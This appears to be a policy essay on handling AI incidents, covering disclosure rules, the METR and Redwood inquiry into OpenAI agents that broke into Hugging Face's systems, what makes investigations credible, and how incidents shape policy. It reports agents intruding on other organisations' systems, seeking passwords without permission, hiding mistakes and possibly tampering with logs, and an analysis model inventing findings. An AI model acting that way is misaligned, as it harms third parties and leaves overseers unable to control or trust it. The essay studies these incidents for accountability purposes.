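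The triggers are a bigger problem than the deadlines. A California official said the break-in didn't meet the state's threshold. The wiki incident didn't clearly fit any of the European categories either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Its officials may therefore have known about the incident before the public did, and the law gave the public no way to find out.

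Companies will probably report more, and sooner, if their reports are confidential, and regulators can compare reports from several companies. But a confidential report doesn't stop rumours, because the public's evidence is as ambiguous as before. If the report comes out later, it can look like proof that the government helped to hide the incident. A regulator could avoid much of this by publishing the date of each report, the company's name and a sentence on what happened.

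SB 53 also prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that labels its early findings as provisional should therefore face less legal risk from a later correction than its lawyers may suggest.

OpenAI's framework covers conduct that the laws don't, and the first six incidents OpenAI published included models that hid their mistakes or looked for passwords they had no permission to use. The framework's weakness is its timetable. Fried and Sabin report that the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline, will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. The break-in and the wiki both involved third parties, so the incidents that outsiders most want to hear about could take the longest to disclose. Employees who think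 the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them, but this offers limited reassurance if executives had already turned down the two employees who wrote to them about monitoring.

### A model first statement

The invented example below gives no cause and uses only facts that OpenAI later said it had by 21 July.

| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| What is known | "During a test, our AI models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Our own alert came on 19 July, and we made the connection on 20 July. We had switched off some safeguards for the test." |
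| What is not known | "We do not know why the models did this or how many other organisations they reached. We have not yet established whether our staff missed earlier warnings, or whether models did anything similar in other tests." |
| Next update | "We will publish an update by noon on 24 July, even if we have learned nothing new. We will mark every correction to this statement with its date." |
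| Who is checking | "Hugging Face is comparing our account with its own records. A security firm that we pay is also checking it. Nobody independent of us has examined our records yet. By 28 July we will announce who will do so and who chose them." |

The list of unknowns would have been the hardest part to approve, because journalists and lawyers could have used it to decide what to investigate. But they investigated those questions without it, and within weeks 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to The Next Web, and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If OpenAI had published this statement, the public would have learned of the warnings from May and June as the answer to a question OpenAI had raised itself.

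The statement would also have committed the company to more work. Once OpenAI had said it was looking for similar conduct in other tests, it would have had to report the wiki soon after officials learned of it. Staying silent for several weeks would have broken a public promise. A company that doesn't intend to follow up should leave out the line about other tests, and readers can draw their own conclusions from the omission.

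The last row is rightly the least reassuring. On 21 July, OpenAI could offer a victim's records and a firm it was paying, but the public could not learn from either whether OpenAI's own records were complete.

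## Investigations: what makes a finding believable

An investigation into an AI incident can be accurate, independent or credible, and one of these qualities doesn't guarantee the others. It is accurate if its findings are true. It is independent to the extent that the party under investigation can't control what the investigators find or publish. It is credible to an audience if that audience believes it, so the same report can be credible in one city and not in another.

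CrowdStrike investigated its own 2024 outage and gave an accurate account of it. Independent investigators can be wrong. In 1979, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that President Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy. It relied heavily on a police sound recording, but a National Academy of Sciences panel later showed that the supposed gunshots on it came about a minute after the shooting. In 1972, Lord Widgery, England's most senior judge, largely cleared the British soldiers who had shot dead 13 civilians in Derry. Much of the British press accepted his report, but many people in Derry called it a whitewash. A second inquiry, under Lord Saville, found in 2010 that none of the people shot had posed a threat of death or serious injury.

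Outsiders can rarely check a report's accuracy, so they look at whether the investigators were independent. Independent investigators aren't necessarily competent, but they are less likely to clear a company that is at fault, so their findings in a company's favour are stronger evidence.

### Six tests of independence

Independence is a matter of degree, because a company can control some parts of an inquiry and not others. It depends on who appoints the investigators, who pays them, what they may see, what period they cover, who can compel evidence and who controls publication.

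A company that appoints its own investigators can choose people it expects to be sympathetic. Paying them may also bias their findings, though researchers who study AI models may care more about future access to a laboratory than about any fee. Even an honest report can mislead if the investigators' access was limited or covered only certain dates. A finding of "no earlier incident" means little if they saw only one week of records. Investigators who can't compel evidence also can't get documents the company won't share or question staff who won't talk.

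A review can be believable even when the company under review controls its publication. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests on a freely downloadable model and disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the text of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Their review was critical, so its publication is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto to suppress bad news.

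Suppose a reviewer would clear 90 percent of safe companies and 30 percent of unsafe ones. A favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Giving the company a veto over publication doesn't change this ratio, because no company would veto a favourable review, but the public never hears the unfavourable ones. A favourable review becomes weaker evidence if a company can secretly commission three reviews and publish whichever it likes. A safe company would almost always have a favourable one to publish, but an unsafe company would too 66 percent of the time, so the ratio drops to about 1.5. Announcing the reviewers before they start work prevents most of this, because people will notice if no report appears.

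### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

OpenAI announced METR's involvement in late July, a month before the findings came out. Wijk and colleagues described their terms in unusual detail.

| Test | Terms of the inquiry | How far it was independent of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR | Hardly, though OpenAI did not employ them |
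| Payment | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 | Mostly |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the agents' messages, and conversations with nine researchers; no use of the main model | Hardly |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the transcripts from 7 July or later | Not at all |
| Compulsion | None; the investigators could ask for more data | Not at all |
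| Publication | The investigators wrote the report and could always describe its scope and terms; OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public | Partly |

The payment matters least, because the $400,000 in credits covered the cost of analysing OpenAI's data and was not income. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Its dependence on future access is a greater concern. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and wrote that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Their admission makes the report more credible overall, but a reader still can't tell which sentences they softened.

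Limits on access affected what the investigators understood. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators said this was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on its premises. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, wrote that their understanding of what had happened and what the agents wanted "shifted greatly" as a result. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the three investigators could have honestly published a materially worse account without knowing it.

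They also tested how complete the final set was by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Outsiders can use a figure like that, but they have to trust OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the rest. The company also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to the investigators, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions, which were about what the agents did and how they reasoned. Explaining why the model was inclined to behave this way would require the details about training.

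The investigators relied on AI to read this material (Perrigo, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, 2026), which led to some errors. GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these mistakes but expected there were others. They could not rule out that the model had lied, though they noticed no case of it. Greenblatt, in a post archived by The Code, wrote that the investigators had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage and had been able to map out the overall story. Having another company's model read the material as well would have been a useful check, at least on mistakes that OpenAI's models might share.

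### What the critics said, and the reply

The inquiry's critics mostly objected to the terms OpenAI had set. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the three investigators some of the most respected people in their field, but protested that a company with so much at stake had chosen them and decided what they saw. They also reported that Greenblatt, one of the three, half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation". Cotra, another investigator, agreed that the public should not have to depend on companies to invite outsiders in. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), Arnold and Llerena complained that outsiders had examined the incident only at OpenAI's discretion, and called for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony.

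Another criticism was about the questions the investigation set out to answer. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argued that an investigation that starts from the model's behaviour helps to build the company's defence. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, all about the models and their behaviour. None of them could have been answered with "managers should have stopped the test". Nguyen and colleagues are right that the choice of questions favoured some explanations over others. They go too far when they write that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions, because that settles in advance whether a model can act against its makers' intentions.

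They used OpenAI's disclosures to make their own case that the company was negligent, counting 64 days from the first warning in May to the end of the shutdown. By their account, OpenAI did not shut down the research models until three days after linking them to the break-in, and found one version still running on 29 July. OpenAI's report was not independent, but it provided some of the best evidence against the company.

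The reply to the critics is that the alternative in August was no outside inquiry, since no law required OpenAI to let anyone in. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered. He found the outside report far more revealing. It showed that agents had recognised the attack as out of bounds before joining in, and it corrected OpenAI's early claim about what the agents were after. A finding that contradicts the company that granted access is good evidence that the investigators weren't merely repeating what it told them.

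Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigation. It deserves that praise as a precedent for early access and for publishing the terms, but it would be a poor one if later companies copied the dates, the list of questions and the right to redact. Such terms may improve. After Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators, Jurkovic and colleagues expected their future work with the company to have different terms.

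### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR had published a much more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before the first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which companies would keep systematic records of cases where agents act against their users' or makers' intentions, and outside researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. METR had reason to expect more such cases, because it had documented 44 incidents across the major developers in a report in May.

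Under the plan, investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause and ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedies would deal with it.

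To answer these questions, investigators would have to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, the developer would also retrain a model without some of its data to test whether the behaviour disappeared. The August inquiry answered much of the first group of questions and almost none of the second. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested publishing a narrower one first, which is reasonable if the full investigation follows.

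LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, writes that American state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer has to keep. Nguyen and colleagues list several bodies with legal powers that did take up the Hugging Face breach, including a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. midian182, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI specifically about the restrictions on independent investigators. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified to the subcommittee on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

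These official inquiries can demand evidence that METR could only request, and they can question people under oath. Those powers matter because, according to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever its reasons, other employees may be less willing to talk to outsiders unless a court order or a law protects them. But attorneys general look for broken laws and senators want to win over voters, so neither has much reason to spend months working out how a training run produced a bad behavior.

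### The transport-safety model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the officials who regulate transport. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take and test wreckage, inspect records and issue subpoenas, and the board decides what to publish.

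The National Transportation Safety Board doesn't decide who is liable. Its rules describe investigations as fact-finding with no opposing sides, and federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence, although courts can admit factual material that investigators collected. This is meant to let pilots and engineers speak more freely, since the report can't be used in a lawsuit against their employer. The board can also name several causes without showing that anybody broke a legal duty. Victims can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges. The separation between explaining an accident and assigning blame is imperfect, since newspapers tend to report the "probable cause" as a verdict.

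The NTSB often releases its evidence before it names a cause. PhillyVoice's *3 findings from NTSB investigation into the Northeast Philly medical jet crash* (2026) describes a large set of documents about a crash that killed eight people in early 2025. The documents pointed to pilot fatigue, gaps in oversight and faulty settings as possible factors, but investigators had still not determined a cause about 18 months after the crash. Anyone who doubts their eventual conclusion will be able to check it against evidence that was already public.

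The board also depends on the companies it investigates. Aircraft makers and airlines supply engineers to help collect the facts, because few other people understand the machines, but the board excludes them from the final analysis. The 1999 RAND study *Safety in the Skies* warned that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest when the companies expect to face lawsuits. Unlike the METR inquiry, the board can seize the wreckage if a company stops cooperating.

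This approach would be difficult to copy for AI. The law requires aircraft to carry recorders built to survive a crash, whereas an AI laboratory decides which logs to keep, and agents may have tampered with them. Aviation investigators also have methods tested over decades of accidents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would undermine human control, so outsiders can't simply verify a company's claims. She wants the underlying evidence published so that other researchers can work out what it means. Eighteen months is a normal wait for findings after a plane crash, but an AI company may have replaced the model involved several times by then.

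### Toyota's electronic throttle

Even an independent inquiry by skilled engineers can leave a dispute unresolved. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator and some pedals could stick. Many drivers suspected that the electronic throttle was also at fault. The federal road-safety regulator asked NASA to investigate, and NASA's engineers spent about ten months examining the cars, their circuits and more than 280,000 lines of software.

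They reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous incidents. They also wrote that this did not vindicate the system, which was too complex for anyone to prove it could not fail. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, was less careful and announced without qualification that there was no electronic cause.

In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard contrary evidence. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped up and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger. Michael Barr, a software expert hired by her side, had studied Toyota's code for much longer than NASA had. He testified that corrupted memory could stop part of the software and leave the throttle open. He also said that information from Toyota had led NASA to believe, wrongly, that the car's memory could detect and correct such errors. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota, which denied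 any defect in its electronics, settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

The verdict doesn't show that NASA was wrong. Barr described a way the software could fail, but the failure would have left no trace, so he couldn't show that it had happened in Bookout's car. The regulator's data from other crashes suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The jurors had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused one accident, while NASA had looked for a fault that could explain reports from across the country.

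NASA does better on most tests of independence than Barr, whom one side was paying. But a lawsuit gave Barr's side the power to demand Toyota's code, time to study it, and a reason to keep looking. If Barr was right about the memory, NASA had in good faith repeated a mistake Toyota made. The same could easily happen in an AI investigation, because investigators have to ask the developer how its systems work.

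The better a search is at finding problems, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an electronic fault exists. If investigators would find such a fault 60 percent of the time and they find nothing, the chance should fall to 15 percent. If they would find it only 20 percent of the time, it should fall only to 26 percent. Investigators who find nothing should therefore estimate what they would probably have missed, as Wijk and colleagues did when they traced the 100 messages. When LaHood said "Period," he gave the public no such estimate.

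### Whether inquiries change beliefs

Official inquiries seem to change public opinion less than investigators hope. The Warren Commission concluded in 1964 that Lee Harvey Oswald had killed Kennedy alone. In a Gallup poll just after the murder in 1963, 52 percent of Americans thought others were involved, and 50 percent still thought so in 1966. The share could have fallen after the report came out and recovered before the 1966 poll. It had risen to 81 percent by 1976, after Watergate and revelations about the CIA had damaged trust in government.

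A more recent case has better-timed polls. In March 2019, the US attorney general published a summary of Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. It said that Mueller had not established a conspiracy between Russia and Donald Trump's campaign. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that week, 48 percent of Americans believed that Trump or someone on his campaign had worked with Russia, down six points from a week earlier. The drop was small after nearly two years of investigation, and not much more than sampling error. But the public had seen only a summary by an official Trump had appointed, so the poll was a weak test of how much the full report could change people's minds.

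What an inquiry finds also affects whether people trust it. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006), an experiment on British public inquiries, found that people considered a report more credible if it criticised the government than if it cleared it. This is partly sound reasoning, because governments usually appoint these inquiries, so a critical report is more surprising. But it is a problem for an innocent company, because the people who most need convincing will treat a favourable finding as evidence against the investigators.

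People high in conspiracy mentality are even harder to convince. Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein (2018) varied the source of claims about history in *Using Power as a Negative Cue*, which reports one correlational study and three experiments with 195, 464 and 225 people. The higher people scored on conspiracy mentality, the less credible they found powerful sources and the more credible they found powerless ones. A judge's title or a government seal may therefore make a report less believable to the people most inclined to suspect a plot. They might find a little-known engineer who reaches the same conclusion from public data more believable, though nobody seems to have tested this on an AI incident.

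Research on fair procedure suggests that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if someone has listened to them. E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and P. Christopher Earley (1990) gave students a task, and the experimenter set a target for it. Students who could give their views before the target was set thought the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only afterwards couldn't change the target, but they still thought the procedure fairer than students who couldn't speak at all. Hearings for victims might help an inquiry in the same way, but the experiment also shows how an organisation could make people feel fairly treated while ignoring what they say.

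Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998) found that a chance to speak mattered most when people had no information about whether the authority was trustworthy. Those who already knew whether it was relied less on the procedure. A visibly fair inquiry should therefore matter most to the many Americans who have no opinion of OpenAI, and much less to committed critics or admirers.

Other researchers think procedure matters less than this work implies. In a series of experiments reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that people's acceptance of a decision depended much more on whether they got the outcome they wanted than on how the decision was made. David Doherty and Jennifer Wolak (2012) found that people's preferred outcome influenced their view of a procedure mainly when its fairness was unclear. That is a good reason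 to publish an inquiry's terms before its results. Most of these studies were about accepting decisions, however, and a person can accept a decision without believing the facts behind it.

### The same finding from four sources

Suppose an AI agent has shut down a hospital's appointment system, and an investigation concludes that the developer took every precaution a careful company would. A listener starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.50 that the developer was careful. The listener might hear the finding from the developer, a firm the developer paid, a regulator, or a panel that includes some of the developer's critics. The probabilities in this example are invented.

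| Source of the finding | Chance of this finding if the company was careful | Chance of this finding if it was negligent | Belief that it was careful, after the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| A paid firm | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| A regulator | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| A panel including critics | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The company's own report should persuade only people who already trust it, or engineers who can check the logs it publishes. OpenAI paid a firm to do the technical investigation of the break-in, and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, identifies the firm as CrowdStrike. Such a firm has a reputation to lose, so its finding deserves more weight if the firm describes what access it had and has published unwelcome results about other clients. People who doubt the company's honesty but not the firm's competence can reasonably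 believe the firm on narrow technical points, such as which server the agents used, without accepting its view on negligence.

Whether people should believe a regulator's finding depends on whom the regulator answers to. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues against a regulator controlled by the White House and for independent standards and audits. Even the NTSB has limited protection from political control, since President Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025. Someone who thinks the government wants to protect AI companies might put the chance of a regulator clearing a negligent company at 0.60. A finding that cleared the company would then raise their belief that it was not negligent only from 0.50 to 0.54.

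The panel should persuade the most people, because critics who clear a company are speaking against their own side. This holds only if the critics saw the same evidence as the other members and were free to publish a dissent. A person high in conspiracy mentality may suspect that the company bought off the critics or chose ones who were never serious. If that person thinks the panel has a 0.30 chance of clearing a negligent company, the finding still moves them to 0.67, further than the paid firm's report moved the undecided listener.

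The order reverses if the investigation finds negligence, because the company's own admission is then more convincing than a finding by its critics. A listener might think that a negligent company would admit it 20 percent of the time and a careful one 1 percent of the time, so an admission raises the probability of negligence from 0.50 to 0.95. A panel swayed by critics might find negligence in 80 percent of cases where it existed and 30 percent of cases where it didn't, so its finding raises the probability only to 0.73. A company that expects an inquiry to clear it therefore has a selfish reason to want its critics on the panel. Keeping them out is slight evidence that it expects a different result, though it may also be worried about its trade secrets.

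## Policy response: too much, too little or aimed at the wrong cause

Governments often choose a policy before investigators have established what caused an incident. They may spend more on preventing a repeat than the danger warrants, omit worthwhile precautions, or pass a sensible rule unrelated to what went wrong.

In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, the political scientist Moshe Maor defined overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, whether those costs and benefits are objective or only perceived. Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, defined underreaction as a slow or insufficient response to an increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all. Scholars had mostly regarded both as errors, but Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argued that politicians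 can also choose them on purpose. After an AI incident, for example, a senator who wants to please angry voters might propose a harsh bill without expecting it to pass.

To judge whether a response is excessive or inadequate, people need an estimate of the harm that would occur if the government did nothing. They also need to know how much of that harm the policy would prevent and what it would cost.

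A policy's benefits and harms are hard to measure even after it has ended. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. Customers could see what they had lost, but nobody could observe any misuse the controls had prevented.

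### What a rule is worth

Suppose a repeat of an AI incident would cost $100 billion, and a proposed rule would remove 30 percent of the risk at a cost of $1 billion a year. These figures are invented. If the chance of a repeat is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the rule would prevent $0.3 billion of it, so passing the rule would be an overreaction. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $5 billion and the rule would prevent $1.5 billion of it, so rejecting the rule would be an underreaction. The rule breaks even at a chance of about 3.3 percent a year.

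Two legislators can agree on the damage from an AI incident, the rule and its cost, and still accuse each other of misjudging the response. Their estimates of the chance of another incident will depend largely on which explanation of the first one they accept. The explanation also determines what kind of policy could help.

| Accepted explanation | What it implies about a repeat | Response that would fit |
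|---|---|---|
| The model acted against its makers' intentions | Likely at any company that trains similar models | General rules on testing, containment and monitoring |
| The company was negligent | Likely at that company, less so at careful ones | Penalties, compensation and closer supervision of that company |
| It was an ordinary security or engineering failure | Unlikely once engineers fix the fault, unless others share it | Technical standards and prompt sharing of the details |
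| It was a publicity stunt | Very unlikely as a safety problem | No safety rule; prosecution for fraud or computer crime |
| A worse event is being hidden | Unknown to anyone outside | Powers to demand records; protection for staff who speak up |
| A hostile person or state did it | Depends on the attacker | Policing, sanctions and better defences |

A legislator who is unsure of the cause can weight each explanation by its probability. Suppose they give one company's negligence a probability of 0.5, a fault common to all advanced models 0.3, and a stunt 0.2. If the yearly chance of a repeat is 1 percent under negligence, 5 percent under a common fault and zero under a stunt, the overall chance is 2 percent and the rule is worth $0.6 billion, which is too little to justify it. If an inquiry then raises the probability of a common fault to 0.7 and lowers negligence to 0.2 and a stunt to 0.1,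 the overall chance rises to 3.7 percent and the rule is worth $1.1 billion. The legislator should now support it, although nobody has learned anything new about the rule or the damage.

The same figures give the value of an inquiry into the cause. Without one, this legislator would reject the rule and gain nothing. An inquiry that settled the cause for certain would have a 30 percent chance of finding a common fault, in which case the legislator would pass the rule, for a net benefit of $0.5 billion a year. The inquiry would therefore be worth up to $150 million for each year the rule was in force.

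The evidence on the Hugging Face break-in supports both negligence and a fault that companies share. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all intruded on other organisations' systems within several months. Penalising only OpenAI would do little to prevent intrusions by the other two companies' agents. But all three companies can also be careless in the same way, especially if they are racing one another. General rules would be the right response in either case.

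Much of the dispute about AI policy concerns disasters larger than any incident so far. Someone who also believes that a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and that the rule would cut that chance by 30 percent too, should value the rule at $3 billion more, which outweighs everything else in the example. Most proposals will therefore seem too weak to people who hold this belief and panicked to people who don't. A small incident gives neither side much evidence about such a rare event.

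### How incidents become policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Officials cannot manage the news in advance, and groups that have been asking for change get a hearing. Birkland found that these events have more effect on policy when an organised group of experts and advocates is ready to use them. In the United States, such a group existed for earthquakes but largely not for hurricanes.

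The break-in fits most of this definition, since lawmakers and the public learned at the same time whose models were responsible. But Birkland also expected the harm to fall on a particular place or community, and the break-in had hardly any victims who could organise and demand action.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why public attention to a problem often doesn't change policy. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon. Advocates often have their preferred solution before the problem appears, then attach it to whatever event occurs. This helps explain how a government can respond quickly with a measure that doesn't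 fit the cause.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) were more worried about overreaction. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* describes how a belief about a danger can spread because people keep hearing it. Some take other people's alarm as evidence, and others go along because voicing doubt would make them look callous. Activists and companies can start such a cascade deliberately. One of the paper's cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on chemical waste, where they thought public fear went beyond the evidence of harm. The same process can spread reassurance. If everyone in a legislature expects colleagues to laugh at talk of an AI escaping, worried members may keep quiet.

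Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain both large and small reactions to hazards with a framework they called the social amplification of risk. Scientists, journalists, agencies and campaigners pass on information about a hazard, and each can strengthen or weaken the signal. The reaction then has further effects, such as lost sales, new regulations or distrust of a whole industry. The framework is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't predict whether a reaction will be large or small. It can fit almost any outcome, because a large reaction counts as amplification and a small one as attenuation.

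### Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 is a good test of these theories because it released little radiation but had enormous political effects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the two million people nearby received an average dose smaller than that of a chest X-ray. At the time, officials contradicted one another for days. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and around 140,000 people left the area. Some of the regulator's experts wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

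Much of what looks like amplification here was a reasonable response to what people knew. Families who heard that the reactor might explode could not wait for the dose estimates. The regulator's errors alarmed them as much as journalists or campaigners did.

The policy response to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident depended on how investigators explained it. In October 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the equipment was basically good enough and that the main problems lay with people and institutions, including the regulator. The government then focused on operator training, control-room design and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. If the commission had blamed only the operators on duty, it might have recommended dismissing them.

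There was also good evidence that more than one plant had the fault, so general rules were justified. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors warned about the problem, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

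The accident probably sped up the decline of nuclear plant construction in the United States by adding delays and costs, but the decline had already begun. Many people credit or blame the accident for ending construction, and utilities did cancel dozens of reactors in the early 1980s. The regulator approved no new ones until 2012. But orders had peaked in 1973, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1975 to 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction had become expensive. People in France heard the same news in 1979, and the country still went on to build dozens of reactors.

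Some of the harm from the response was easy to miss, because regulators see the accidents they are trying to avoid much more clearly than the pollution from whatever replaces a closed plant. Edson Severnini (2017) studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which shut down two nuclear plants in 1985, when scrutiny of the industry had become stricter. Coal plants replaced most of the lost power, air pollution increased around them, and babies born in the worst-affected places appear to have been smaller. To judge whether the United States overreacted, one would have to weigh that harm against the accidents that stricter supervision prevented.

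Birkland's and Kingdon's theories fit this case fairly well. The accident was sudden and public, and organised critics of nuclear power were ready for it. Kuran and Sunstein's cascade explains some of the fear, but officials' mistakes also contributed to it. None of these theories could have predicted that the main reform would be better training, which came from the commission's findings about the cause.

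### When is an incident a warning?

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether an incident will lead to the policies they want. Optimists argue that AI risk seems abstract until something happens, and that a shock makes it real to voters and politicians at the same time. Their best example is Chernobyl. Within five months of the explosion in April 1986, governments had agreed on two treaties, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and the other on helping the countries affected.

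But Chernobyl had features that made a fast treaty easier, and an AI incident may lack them. Radioactive fallout crossed borders, instruments could trace it to its source, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the staff to draft a treaty. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but led to a voluntary action plan. If the cause of an AI incident remained in dispute for months and no comparable agency could take charge, a fast treaty would be unlikely.

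Pessimists expect an incident to persuade only people who already have some understanding of the danger. They expect everyone else to be confused and to use an explanation they already know, as many Spaniards did when they blamed renewable energy for the 2025 blackout. This view implies that the risk should be explained now, because there will be too little time after an incident. A shock can also push policy in the opposite direction from the one its interpreters intended. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans saw that they might be falling behind, and Congress spent more on science.

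The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a more basic objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*. He argued that people can't observe that an event is a warning shot; they have to conclude it. By definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone who doubts the danger can call the event a minor bug that engineers easily fixed. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is promising only to be convinced by something convincing. His main example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. The threats were empty, so people joked about them. Gwern expected real warnings to look just as clumsy, since the first systems to attempt something dangerous will mostly be bad at it.

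Under Bayes' rule, a near miss can reasonably alarm one person and reassure another. Suppose that in a dangerous world, AI agents escape from a test in 40 percent of years and half of those escapes end in disaster. The chance of a near miss, meaning an escape without disaster, is then 20 percent. If agents in a safe world escape in 10 percent of years and only a tenth of those escapes end in disaster, the chance is 9 percent. A near miss is then evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 2.2. But another person may think that agents escape in 30 percent of years even in a safe world, because test environments are always leaky. For that person, the chance of a near miss in a safe world is 27 percent, so the same event is slightly reassuring.

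Near misses seem to reassure people too easily. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found in experiments that managers whose projects had escaped failure by luck received almost as much credit as managers whose projects had succeeded, and that people who knew of past near misses took more risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) later found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss reminded them how close the harm had come, and less cautious when it showed only that they had escaped.

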